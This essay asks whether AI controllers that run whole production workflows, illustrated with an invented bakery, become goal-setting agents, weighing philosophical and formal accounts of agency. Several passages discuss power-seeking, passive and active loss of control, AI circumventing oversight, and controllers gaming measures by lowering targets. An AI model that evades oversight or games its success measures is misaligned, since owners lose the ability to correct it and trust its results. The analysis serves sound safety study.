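# Do narrow AI systems that run whole production workflows become agents that set goals?

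## Narrow systems, goals and control of a workflow

Narrow AI is competent in one domain or a fixed set of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting protein structures. General AI would be competent across most domains, including tasks that nobody built it for. Narrow systems have mostly done single jobs inside processes that people organised. Some AI systems now organise the process itself by dividing up the work, giving the pieces to people or machines, and measuring the results. It is an open question whether a system with that much control over production is setting goals. If it is, it may have become an agent, something that can act in pursuit of goals, while still competent in only one trade.

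Existing AI systems do not support the expectation that independence arrives together with breadth, somewhere near the human level. That expectation follows from a common picture that places all AI systems on a single line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes and criticises this picture, in which narrow systems count as subhuman however well they do their one job, artificial general intelligence (AGI) sits at about the human level, and superintelligence exceeds people in practically every domain.

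### Breadth and autonomy

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper also titled *Position*, classifies AI systems by how many tasks they can do and how well they do them. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is classed as both narrow and superhuman. Autonomy is rated separately on six levels: no AI, AI as a tool, as a consultant, as a collaborator, as an expert, and as a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but designers and users choose the level. Under this classification, a car that could drive itself anywhere would probably still be narrow AI.

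In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade autonomy and generality from 0 to 5, alongside the complexity of a system's goals and its effect on its surroundings. They give a Waymo driverless taxi 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, and ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. These grades are judgements, not measurements, but their direction is hard to dispute, since the taxi does more without help and the chatbot can do more kinds of thing.

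A developer can also set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, so a capable agent can stop at regular intervals for a user's comments, and a fairly weak one can work alone if its task is simple and well scoped. But most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and these benchmarks cannot show how much supervision a developer has built in.

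Autonomy in this sense still means only the absence of supervision. The EU AI Act, as *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) quotes it, refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention. By that wording alone, an oven that runs unattended all night has some autonomy, regardless of who decided what it should do.

### Automation, assistance, autonomy and "wide AI"

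The AI researcher François Chollet, in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, does put goals at the centre. He divides AI into three kinds:

- Cognitive automation encodes human abstractions in software, either as hand-written rules or by fitting a curve to a great many labelled examples, and uses the software for tasks that people normally perform.
- Cognitive assistance applies the same technology to help people understand things and make better decisions. An image generator inside a designer's software is his example.
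- Cognitive autonomy would be an artificial mind that exists for its own sake, sets its own goals in an open-ended way and adapts to circumstances its creators did not foresee.

Assistance differs from automation only in how it is used, but Chollet considers autonomy a different category. He argues that improving automation only yields better automation, just as improving clocks does not lead to a time machine. His essay is undated, but he wrote it when the robotaxi company Cruise was offering rides in a private test. At that time, he judged autonomy to be science fiction for the foreseeable future and described AI as suited to problems that people can define very narrowly or illustrate with many precise examples. Current agents, however, accept loosely worded jobs and work out the steps themselves. The distinction between performing a task and choosing one's own ends does not depend on either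 of his claims.

Chollet later turned the idea into a benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. Before its release, The Decoder reported that it would assess the capacity to set and pursue goals independently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines goal-setting as identifying interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions. The test-taker is placed in an unfamiliar game-like environment and has to infer even what counts as winning. But the designers have already set the winning condition, so a high score would show that a system can work out what someone else wants from it, which falls well short of choosing its own goals.

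Other writers have proposed a category between narrow and general. Erik J. Larson, a critic of claims about machine minds, uses the term "Wide AI" in Mind Matters' *Surprise* (2025) for language models that can converse on a broad range of topics. In a sequel, Mind Matters' *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance*, he maintains that these models are still automation because engineers must always translate a problem into a form that a computer can process and then specify the steps. He attributes the models' breadth to the scale of their training, which in his view removes neither requirement. He also believed that scaling had reached its limits by September 2025. That claim has dated, but his argument about representation can stand without it. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column to the DeepMind table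 for diverse and complex tasks across several domains.

The middle category is useful here because a wide system can have a narrow job. If a firm puts a language model in charge of its deliveries, the model can do far more than manage deliveries, and only its instructions and permissions limit it to that job.

### The bakery controller

In an invented example, a bakery owner wants to sell good bread to the neighbourhood and make a living from it. This is the bakery's final goal, meaning the one pursued for its own sake. Having enough flour on Thursday is a subgoal, an aim that someone adopts because it serves another goal. The owner can't track good service to the neighbourhood every day, but can track a proxy measure, such as loaves sold per hour of paid work. Optimisation means steering a process towards outcomes that rank high on some measure. The owner installs an AI controller and hands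 it more decisions each year.

| Level | What the controller does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds an oven at a set temperature | The temperature and everything else |
| 2 | Schedules batches | Staffing, supplies and what makes a schedule good |
| 3 | Assigns staff and orders flour | Targets and measures of success |
| 4 | Chooses targets and measures of success | What the bakery is for |
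| 5 | Decides what the bakery is for | Nothing, unless they can take the decision back |

Controllers at every level optimise. Even the oven control, at the lowest level, reduces the gap between the actual and set temperatures. In general, a controller searches the available plans *x* for one that maximises a measure *M(x)*. Up to level 3, people supply *M*. At level 4, the controller selects *M*, and the quality of its choice depends on how well *M* tracks the owner's purpose, which nobody has written down in full. At level 5, the controller selects the purpose.

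Suppose that at level 3 the owner has chosen loaves sold per hour of work as the measure. One plan sells 900 loaves for 60 hours of work, or 15 an hour. Another drops the slow sourdough that regular customers come for and sells 800 loaves for 50 hours, or 16 an hour. The controller chooses the second plan because it scores higher, though the owner would think it worse. Dropping the sourdough has become a subgoal that nobody asked for. A controller at level 4 has more authority over measures, so it might bring the bakery closer to its purpose by adding a measure of returning customers, or take it further away by settling on a measure that is merely easy to score well on.

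Existing scales do not separate levels 4 and 5 clearly. The top grade of goal complexity in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel covers an agent that can both interpret underspecified objectives and generate its own goal structures without bound. Interpreting "run a good bakery" is level 4 work, and the owner's purpose still governs it. Generating new goal structures without bound could take the controller to level 5. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) prefers Bernard Zeigler's three-level model of autonomy from 1990, partly because it allows for an agent that develops its own objectives.

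Workflow control means deciding which tasks a whole production process includes, which people or machines do them, in what order, and how to measure success. A controller at level 3 has much of this control, and one at level 4 has all of it. Engineers now discuss similar ideas. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) includes self-running supply chains and unmanned manufacturing among the applications on its scale of agents' capability. It grades what an agent can do separately from what an organisation lets it do, so a controller able to work at level 4 may have permission only for level 2.

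### From workflow control to an agent beyond direction

Three claims lead from the bakery to the worry that such systems could escape human direction:

1. Controlling a whole workflow means choosing its tasks and its measures of success.
2. Choosing tasks and measures is setting goals.
3. A system that sets goals over a wide enough range is an agent of the kind that could escape human direction.

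The definition of workflow control makes the first claim true, but only for a controller at level 4. People dispute whether a narrow system could get that far. The driverless taxi suggests that it could. Morris and colleagues also think it possible that narrow AI performing at the level of the best one per cent of skilled adults could support an arrangement in which the AI leads and people give guidance or perform subtasks. This is close to the bakery at level 3. Yet they add that high autonomy may work well only with strong metacognitive and social abilities, such as recognising when to ask for help or modelling what other people think. They treat metacognitive abilities as a prerequisite of generality. Managing a staff rota constantly requires such abilities, for example when a baker's child falls ill or two colleagues refuse to share a shift. Driving is a demanding but fairly stable set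 of tasks, so the taxi is weaker evidence about management than it first appears. The controller that reaches level 4 may well be a wide system with a narrow job, like the AI agents that have run real shops in trials.

Choosing tasks and measures plainly involves setting subgoals, but it has not been shown to involve setting final goals. A Waymo taxi sets subgoals when it chooses routes and balances speed against comfort, but the passenger still chooses the destination. A sceptic can say that the bakery controller at level 4 is in the same position, with a longer chain of subgoals. That is only limited reassurance, because the standard argument about power-seeking concerns subgoals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that a strongly goal-directed agent, whatever its goal, will probably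 do better with more resources, assured survival and nobody able to interfere, and so has a reason to seek all three. The argument does not require the agent to have chosen its final goal. If the argument is sound, a controller at level 3 or 4 could become dangerous while pursuing a final goal that its owner supplied in good faith. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) traces possible loss of control to goals that people specify badly, and to systems that learn the wrong goal even when the specification was right.

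Whether a wider range of tasks makes a system an agent is the least settled of the three matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as one of four constituents of agency, so on their account a system with a wider range is more of an agent. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, looks instead at where a course of action comes from. He gives the example of the Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a cluster of computers in a state its developers have declared. It runs for long periods and acts unprompted, but it follows a policy that a person fixed beforehand, so Foster denies that it is an agent. On his account, an agent generates its course of action while running and may pursue subgoals that nobody specified. By this test, a controller could run an entire bakery on fixed rules without being an agent. A system with a much smaller job, such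 as tracing late flour deliveries by whatever means it can devise, might be one. Foster treats the difference as a continuum, and he leaves open who may create or change a goal and which constraints a subgoal inherits. Philosophers have also proposed conditions for agency beyond optimisation.

The answers matter because they point to different dangers. Uuk and colleagues use the International AI Safety Report's distinction between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems, out of trust or under competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss of control, the system itself circumvents or opposes oversight. A bakery or an industry could passively lose control even if its controllers never resisted anyone. The remedy would be for people to keep choosing the measures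 and to stay competent to do so. This would not be enough with a system that resists correction, since it might work around the people in authority.

The evidence for active loss of control is thin so far. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties that would contribute to it, including agency, self-preservation and strategic deception, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the test settings were often artificial. The review also leaves out passive loss of control, which is the kind that a workflow controller most obviously makes possible.

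Severe harm does not require general AI either. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that narrow AI may be more than sufficient to disrupt civilisation profoundly, and cites the algorithms that select content on social media. The EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control among the risks that must be assessed, but it applies to general-purpose AI, so even a controller that ran every bakery in a country would fall outside it if all its parts were narrow.

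## What philosophers require of an agent beyond optimisation

An oven control optimises, but few people would call it an agent. Philosophers disagree about what it lacks. The candidates include intentions, behaviour that goals help to explain, the ability to keep itself in existence, and respect for limits that no gain can outweigh. The bakery controller may come closer to being an agent as its owner hands it more decisions, depending on which of these an agent needs.

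### Five accounts of agency

Donald Davidson gave what philosophers call the standard theory its modern form in 1963. On this theory, an agent is something that acts intentionally, and an action is intentional when the agent's own beliefs and desires both cause it and give a reason for it. A baker who turns on the oven at five because she wants fresh rolls at seven acts intentionally, but not if she knocks the switch with her elbow, even though the oven heats up either way. Davidson later raised a problem for the theory. A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that he loses his grip. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Beliefs and desires must therefore cause an action in the right way for it to be intentional, and philosophers have never agreed on what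 that way is.

The standard theory faces a more basic objection when applied to machines. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) criticises it for depending on mental states when AI systems already show agent-like behaviour without any that people can confirm. If we are unsure whether a scheduling program has desires, we cannot use the theory to decide whether it is an agent.

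On Daniel Dennett's account, a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as a rational agent helps to predict what it will do. Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* contrasts a chess program with a pocket calculator. Expecting the chess program to go after the queen helps an opponent predict its moves, so the program has goals in this sense. The calculator has none, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or restoring, and assuming that it wants the right sum does not improve predictions of what it will do.

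The usual objection to Dennett's view is that it is too generous. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in an enormous table its makers filled in beforehand. Ascribing beliefs and goals to the machine would predict its talk as well as it predicts a person's, although the machine works nothing out. Dennett did require that the stance track real patterns in behaviour, so an ascription that predicts badly is wrong. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, uses this requirement to argue against people who treat chatbots as agents. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers trusted ChatGPT to confirm that the judgments it had cited were real, but it had invented them. This refutes only the assumption that ChatGPT was bound by the truth. Dung suggests that the goal of accurate text prediction fits language models better, and a model with that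 goal might well produce convincing citations.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed three criteria for agency that also don't require mental states. Under these criteria, an agent interacts with its environment, operates without direct outside control, and adapts by learning from experience. Wissuchek and Zschech point out that the criteria don't include goals. A light installation that responds to passers-by, runs unattended and changes its patterns with experience would meet them without trying to achieve anything.

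Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde put goals back in with their 2009 account of minimal agency. It has three conditions:

- Individuality: the system is distinct from its environment.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system itself is a source of activity, and does more than undergo what the environment does to it.
- Normativity: the system regulates its activity by norms, so that it can succeed or fail.

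Wissuchek and Zschech read individuality as existing as a distinct entity, and normativity as following goals or objectives. Much business software would meet both conditions on that reading. The original definition is stricter, since a system has to define its own individuality and its activity has to help sustain it. The model case is a simple cell, which builds the membrane that holds it together. No current business software defines and sustains itself in this way. Engineers decide where a program begins and ends, and other people pay for its electricity. Critics can object that self-maintenance seems irrelevant when a machine can plan a bakery's whole year. On the strict reading, a bacterium is an agent but a controller that outwits its owner is not. A defender can answer that things go well or badly for the bacterium itself, whereas the controller's failures matter only to other people.

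Dung doubts that any single condition can do all the work that people want from the concept, and describes agency along five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks certain states in many kinds of situation and restores them after a disturbance.
- Autonomy: it starts its own activity and relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy: it affects the world without somebody else's help.
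- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons. Dung considers it enough for this that a system has beliefs it can combine and update, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

A system with no goal-directedness is not an agent. Above that minimum, Dung counts one system as having more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. Many pairs therefore have no overall ranking. For example, a chatbot without tools may plan better than a robot vacuum cleaner, but the vacuum cleaner starts by itself and moves dust.

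The weak point of Dung's account is its choice of dimensions. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* uses eight, including embodiment and how well a system's parts work together, neither of which is on Dung's list. Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) uses seven. Dung defends his selection mainly by its usefulness for comparing people, animals and machines, so someone with a different purpose could choose a different list.

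### Goals that come from outside

A workflow controller usually gets its purpose from its owner. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) regards this as a decisive reason to call AI systems tools. He holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision, and ultimately responsibility. In his view, AI systems have their "intentions" set externally and behave deterministically, varying only where developers have deliberately added random parameters, as in ChatGPT. He argues that even a machine called autonomous only pursues tasks whose goals and rules somebody else has fixed.

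Two parts of this case are weak. The appeal to determinism does little to support it, because many philosophers think that human choices could be both determined and free. Rehak also goes too far in denying that current systems have any internal representations. Dung describes reinforcement learning systems (programs trained by reward and penalty) that represent which states follow from which actions and use this information to choose. However, the claim about the source of goals does not depend on either point and needs a separate answer.

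In *Human Goals Are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Elena Popa argues that AI systems can identify and pursue goals, but that they rely on the human goals and values that went into their design to do so. On her view, human goals are therefore part of what makes up AI agency, and moral responsibility remains with people. A bakery controller could then be an agent that depends on human goals, whereas Rehak would deny that it is an agent in any meaningful sense.

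One reply is that human goals come from outside too. Chai and Railton observe that people acquire most of their goals through social learning. Natural selection gave them hunger and fear before anyone taught them anything. An apprentice who bakes because his parents owned a bakery and his employer hands him a list is still an agent. Dung explicitly requires a good account of agency to be neutral about origins, since otherwise two systems with the same abilities could differ in agency merely because one evolved and an engineer built the other.

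Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, focuses on who has authority over an agent rather than where its goals came from. Ferreira calls an agent delegated if somebody holds a mandate over it and autonomous if nobody does. A mandate is a revocable authorisation for the agent to act on that person's behalf. By this definition, an agent can be autonomous even if its goals originally came from outside. If a bakery's owner died without a successor and its controller kept running, the controller would change from delegated to autonomous with no change to its program.

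The reply shows that an outside cause cannot by itself disqualify a system, but not that AI systems have whatever makes human goals a person's own. The apprentice can come to dislike baking and leave, or decide that he cares about bread after all. If the controller can do nothing comparable, Rehak's objection still stands, though it is better stated as a claim about what the system can do with a goal once it has one.

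### Having a goal, choosing means and revising the goal

A system can have a goal without choosing the means to it. Dung separates two ways of controlling behaviour that look alike from outside. In habitual control, the system has learned a value for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest value. In goal-directed control, it represents the outcomes separately and works out

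value of action *a* = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × V(outcome),

where P is the probability of each outcome and V is how good it is. Researchers tell the two apart in animals by making an outcome less valuable and watching whether behaviour changes at once.

The same test would work in the bakery. Suppose the café that buys the rye bread closes. A habitual controller has learned to assign a high value to baking rye on Mondays, and it keeps baking until enough unsold loaves have lowered that value. A goal-directed controller that receives news of the closure can recalculate and stop the same day. Both have the goal of selling bread in the sense that attributing it to them helps predict their behaviour, but only the goal-directed controller responds directly to the value of the outcome.

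An agent that chooses means over several steps must also appreciate instrumental value, the worth that something has because it makes a later success possible. Training by reward can produce this appreciation, since it favours the largest total reward over the quickest one. A controller might buy flour early, at a small loss, so that it can fill a large Easter order. Chai and Railton report that people still specify the goals of most AI agents, which are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. They nevertheless call these systems agents. They add that the general idea of agency does not require goals to come from outside, and that people and other natural agents form and change their end goals as well as their subgoals.

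A controller can revise the measure it uses to pursue a final goal, or it can revise the final goal itself. A bakery's owner might tell the controller to cut waste, and after a month the controller might replace the target "fewer unsold loaves" with "fewer unsold loaves and fewer customers turned away". It would then have changed its measure to serve the owner's purpose better. If it decided that the bakery should exist to make money for an animal shelter, it would have changed the final goal. Only the second kind of change takes the controller from level 4 to level 5. Dung's condition for high autonomy is that a system can develop novel goals its designer did not intentionally give it. This condition does not distinguish between the two cases, because his minimal sense of "goal" includes subgoals.

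### Sarma's argument that optimisers cannot respond to norms

Sarma holds that no amount of skill with goals would be enough. What separates agents from instruments, on this account, is whether norms can govern them, and optimisation rules that out. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is a system that norms can govern. A norm, such as "do not assert anything without sufficient evidence", applies even in situations that nobody foresaw, so no finite list of rules can replace it.
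2. Every physical system has limited bandwidth, energy and computing power. Its ways of selecting information, deciding when to stop and taking short cuts will sometimes fail, and it needs a monitor to catch the failures.
3. A monitor that worked by reasoning would rely on the capacity it was checking. It would need a further monitor, and so on without end. An agent therefore needs an alarm that interrupts directly, as pain pulls a hand off a hot stove.
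4. With such an alarm, an agent can treat some boundaries as absolute and stop when something threatens them. Sarma calls these abilities incommensurability and apophatic responsiveness, and considers them necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.
5. In an optimisation-based system, maximising an objective determines every step. Sarma's main case is language models trained with human feedback. Developers use people's rankings of answers to build a model that gives each answer a single score, and then train the language model to score highly.
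6. A single score makes every value tradeable, and a maximiser moves on to the best remaining option when it should stop.

It follows that optimisation-based systems cannot respond to norms, whatever their size, and that they are instruments.

Sarma illustrates the last premise with numbers. If accuracy contributes 100 points and pleasing the user contributes 10, the system will give up accuracy once doing so brings 101 points of satisfaction. But this assumes that satisfaction can rise that far. If the designer caps it at 50, it cannot make up for a guaranteed loss of the 100 points for accuracy. The system might still risk that loss, since a 20 per cent chance of it is an average loss of only 20 points, which satisfaction could outweigh. Sarma is therefore right that a weight in a score is not an absolute boundary, but wrong that every boundary must fail under enough pressure.

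Some forms of optimisation do not use a single score. A controller could rank plans by safety and consider profit only to break exact ties. No amount of profit could then make up for a loss of safety, and mathematicians have shown that no single real-valued score can represent such a ranking when both quantities vary continuously. Sarma answers that an optimiser must decide when it has done enough for its first objective, and that this threshold reveals how it trades one objective against the other. That is true of a controller that settles for "safe enough", but a strict ranking has no such threshold. A controller that used a strict ranking might, however, almost never consider profit.

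The fifth premise is the weakest. A trained language model does not normally use its reward score when it answers a question. Training has adjusted its weights to raise the score, and the trained model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and usually samples from them. Sarma makes the same distinction for humans. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but the mechanisms it produced work by their own logic and can even override urges. The argument does not show why training could not produce similar mechanisms. Whether it has done so in a particular model is an empirical question. Sarma cites the success of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, as a sign that refusals are only strong preferences. This is reasonable evidence about those models, but it cannot establish what every optimising process must produce.

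The alarm also has problems. The regress shows that a monitor that reasons cannot guarantee its own reliability, but a direct interrupt can fail too, and people manage with fallible monitors of both kinds. Sarma contrasts a human pilot, who abandons a procedure when the instruments contradict one another, with an autopilot that carries on. Real autopilots disconnect when their airspeed readings disagree, as one did on Air France flight 447 in 2009. Sarma would presumably class this as a built-in rule and deny that the autopilot had recognised a norm. Sarma also treats a safety filter as external management of an optimiser, not as part of an agent. But a workflow controller has many parts, and whether its filter belongs to "the system" is partly a matter of convention. Sarma leaves open whether a hybrid with an independent interrupt could qualify as an agent.

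Observing a system's behaviour is unlikely to settle whether it is an agent. Sarma predicts that optimising systems will flatter, invent facts and give reasoning that does not determine their conclusions, and researchers have documented all three in language models. But people also flatter and bluff. Sarma treats the human cases as lapses by beings who could have stopped, and the machine cases as mathematically necessary. Similar behaviour therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on what one already believes about the system.

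A narrower version of the argument does apply to workflow control. If the bakery controller's measure gives a rest break 5 points and nothing else protects breaks, the controller will cancel a break for 6 points of extra sales. An owner who wants breaks to be untouchable has to rule out schedules without breaks before the controller scores them.

### Synthetic teleology

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* takes nearly the opposite view of what software can do. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) argues that AI agents are moving beyond optimisation because they can revise their own objectives. It calls this capacity synthetic teleology, "teleology" being the explanation of things by their purposes, and describes it with two main equations:

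Δₜ = Eval(Gₜ, Sₜ)

Gₜ₊₁ = f(Gₜ, Sₜ, Δₜ, Eₜ)

G is the current goal, S is the situation as the system represents it, and E is the set of constraints in force, such as a budget or an ethical rule. An evaluation step measures the mismatch Δ between G and S. The function f then produces the next goal, taking E into account. Ordinary planning follows, and the cycle repeats.

In the paper's worked example, an agent sets out to survey research on agentic AI in finance. It finds few papers, registers a large mismatch, and changes its goal to a general survey with a subsection on finance. The paper counts this as revising an objective, whereas ordinary optimisation would only look for better ways to reach the original one. The paper treats a goal as the system's own if it works as an internal variable that feedback can preserve, change or drop. By this definition, a system can have its own goals without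 consciousness or desire.

The example shows less than the paper claims. The user still wants a useful survey, and the agent has found a more workable version of the request, as a good research assistant would, perhaps after asking. This is level 4 work, because the agent chooses a target that still serves somebody else's purpose. The designer also wrote Eval and f, or chose the model that performs them, so a sceptic can say that the goal still comes from outside, but in a more general form, something like "keep the mismatch small within the constraints". The paper partly answers this by granting that designers start the system off but arguing that users, institutions and the system's own revisions then shape its purposes. That is plausible for a system that runs for years, but it hardly describes one that finishes a literature review in an afternoon.

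Another risk is that a controller can shrink the mismatch by lowering its target instead of doing better work. If the bakery misses a target of 900 loaves, changing the target to 700 closes the gap immediately. Teleological coherence, one of the paper's proposed measurements, treats a revision as coherent when it reduces the mismatch, so it could count the lower target as coherent. Another measurement tracks whether revisions break the constraints in E, which would help only if somebody had included a minimum output among them. The paper also proposes tests for its measurements, but reports no experimental results.

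Synthetic teleology does not refute Sarma, because it concerns a system's ability to change its goals, while Sarma's proposal concerns the ability to treat a boundary as absolute and stop when it is threatened. A system could have either ability without the other. The paper proposes enforcing constraints partly by filtering plans and goal changes, which Sarma would count as managing an instrument from outside.

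### Verdicts on the bakery controller

The writers of these accounts do not discuss a controller of this kind, so the verdicts below are inferences from their conditions.

| Account | Level 2: schedules batches | Level 3: assigns staff, orders flour | Level 4: chooses targets and measures | Level 5: decides what the bakery is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | Only if its own beliefs and desires cause its choices | Same | Same | Same |
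| Dennett | Agent, if goals help to predict it | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Floridi and Sanders | Only if it runs unaided and learns | Same | Same | Same |
| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (strict reading) | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Only if its activity also sustains it |
| Dung | Minimal agent, with little efficacy if people carry out the schedule | More efficacy and planning | More autonomy, if it develops new goals | High autonomy; intentionality only if it reflects on its reasons |
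| Rehak | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool, unless it has intentions of its own and decides consciously |
| Sarma | Instrument, if maximising settles every step | Same | Same | Same |
| Synthetic teleology | Not yet, as its targets are fixed | Not yet | Agent, if its own evaluation drives the revisions | Agent |

Several rows barely change from left to right because those accounts of agency depend much more on how the controller works than on how much of the bakery it runs. Handing over more decisions makes the clearest difference on Dung's account and on synthetic teleology. A firm could therefore give a controller the whole workflow without making it an agent on Sarma's account or the standard theory.

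Some of the disagreements concern facts. Engineers can find out whether a controller recalculates when an outcome loses its value, whether it stays within a limit when crossing it would bring a large reward, and whether it changes its targets without instruction. It is also a factual question whether the controller has beliefs or reflects on its reasons, but that is much harder to test. There is no agreed test for the conscious decision that Rehak requires.

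Other disagreements are largely about the word "agent". Rehak agrees with Chai and Railton that people set the goals of most current AI systems, but Chai and Railton still call many of these systems agents. A defender of the strict reading of minimal agency and a follower of Dennett could agree on everything a scheduler did and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. Dung notes that if agency has a nature independent of anyone's purposes, there is a right answer about how to define it. He leaves open whether it does, and argues about definitions on the basis of their usefulness.

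Another dispute concerns responsibility. Rehak worries that talk of AI agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy them, and Sarma wants people to remain accountable. Both concerns can be met while still calling these systems agents. Ferreira uses the term and makes a delegated agent answerable to the person who holds the mandate. For Ferreira, an autonomous agent remains the responsibility of its owner, who must keep the power to shut it down.

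The risks depend on a system's particular traits. Crook describes those of a video recommender, setting aside whether it is an agent. It pursues watch time effectively and learns what keeps each user watching, but it has no body and acts only when someone opens the site, so people do not recognise that they are dealing with something whose aims may conflict with theirs. Scheduling software could have a similar profile, and a baker whose shifts changed might not think of it as pursuing anything. Dung assumes for the sake of argument that agency matters to the danger of AI systems seeking power, and identifies goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning as relevant, but considers the role of intentionality unclear. A controller at level 3 could score well on the first four.

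## Formal definitions that separate agents from other optimisers

Disputes over whether a controller is an agent are hard to settle while nobody says how to check. Computer scientists have turned several of the philosophers' ideas, above all Dennett's intentional stance, into formulas and experimental procedures. Three schedulers for the bakery will serve as test cases:

- The fixed-rule scheduler follows a table that an engineer wrote, with so many batches of rye on a Monday and more after a day when the shop sold out.
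- The retrained scheduler starts with the same table, but every Sunday a program refits it to the week's results so that the bakery sells more loaves per hour of work.
- The orchestrator is an AI system that divides a job into tasks and gives them to other AI systems or people. Here it is a language model with fixed weights. The owner types an instruction, and the model plans the day, orders supplies, messages the staff and reads their replies.

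### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as a part of the world that moves from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small target set of configurations, and gets back on course after a disturbance. In the bakery, the target set might be every day that ends with nearly empty shelves and no customer turned away. To apply the definition, one would start different days with too much flour, too little flour or a baker missing, break a mixer at noon, and check whether each day still ended in the target set.

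Flint's definition requires no assumptions about beliefs or desires, but it covers many systems, including a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the sides and returns after a nudge. A more serious difficulty for workflow control is that the system that converges is the whole bakery, including its ovens and staff. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Flint leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint does propose a further property, redirectability, which roughly means that a change to the system can point it at a different target. They reply that a change to almost any part will alter where the system ends up. For example, both a new target number in the scheduler and a broken oven change the bakery's output.

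### The Bayesian test

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A device model maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent model consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually picks the best action for that goal. The observer gives each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half and applies Bayes' rule:

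P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each likelihood on the right is a weighted average over many candidates, since there are many possible goals and many possible rules.

Suppose a scheduler chooses between two plans every morning for ten days and always picks the one that sells more loaves per hour. Under an agent model with that goal, each choice has a probability of 0.9, so all ten have a likelihood of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. Under a coin-flip model, the likelihood is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the scheduler is an agent is 0.349 / (0.349 + 0.00098), or about 99.7 per cent.

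The observer could instead replace the coin with a device that follows the rule "choose the plan with fewer kinds of bread". If the plan with fewer kinds was also the better seller on all ten mornings, and each choice has a probability of 0.9 under this rule too, the two likelihoods are equal and the probability of an agent falls to 50 per cent. If the observer keeps both devices and splits the device weight equally between them, the probability of an agent is about 67 per cent, although the scheduler's behaviour is the same in all three calculations.

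Predicting the choices better than a coin therefore shows only that they were not random. More mornings of the same kind would not help distinguish an agent from the matching rule, so the observer needs a morning when the goal and the rule recommend different plans. If the plan with more kinds of bread is the better seller on day eleven and the scheduler picks it, the probability that the scheduler is an agent rises from 50 to 90 per cent, because that choice had a probability of 0.9 under the agent model and 0.1 under the rule.

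Orseau and colleagues tried their test on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each agent model had one balloon as its goal and allowed for mistakes. The device models reacted only to the cell ahead and the last move, which still left about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The test classified the triangle as a device when it ran in circles and when it followed the walls, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid them. It classified the triangle as an agent when it went straight to a balloon, and even when it took 66 steps to reach one 36 steps away. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the test put the probability that it was a device at 92 per cent, though neither kind of model predicted its moves well.

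In another run, the triangle changed its target halfway. The observer strongly favoured the agent explanation if it allowed for changes of goal, but favoured the device explanation if it did not. An observer would also have to allow for changes of goal when judging an orchestrator that receives a new instruction every morning.

The test also depends on how simple each description is. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would mostly be a long list of numerical weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. A system can therefore count as an agent on this test without planning while it runs.

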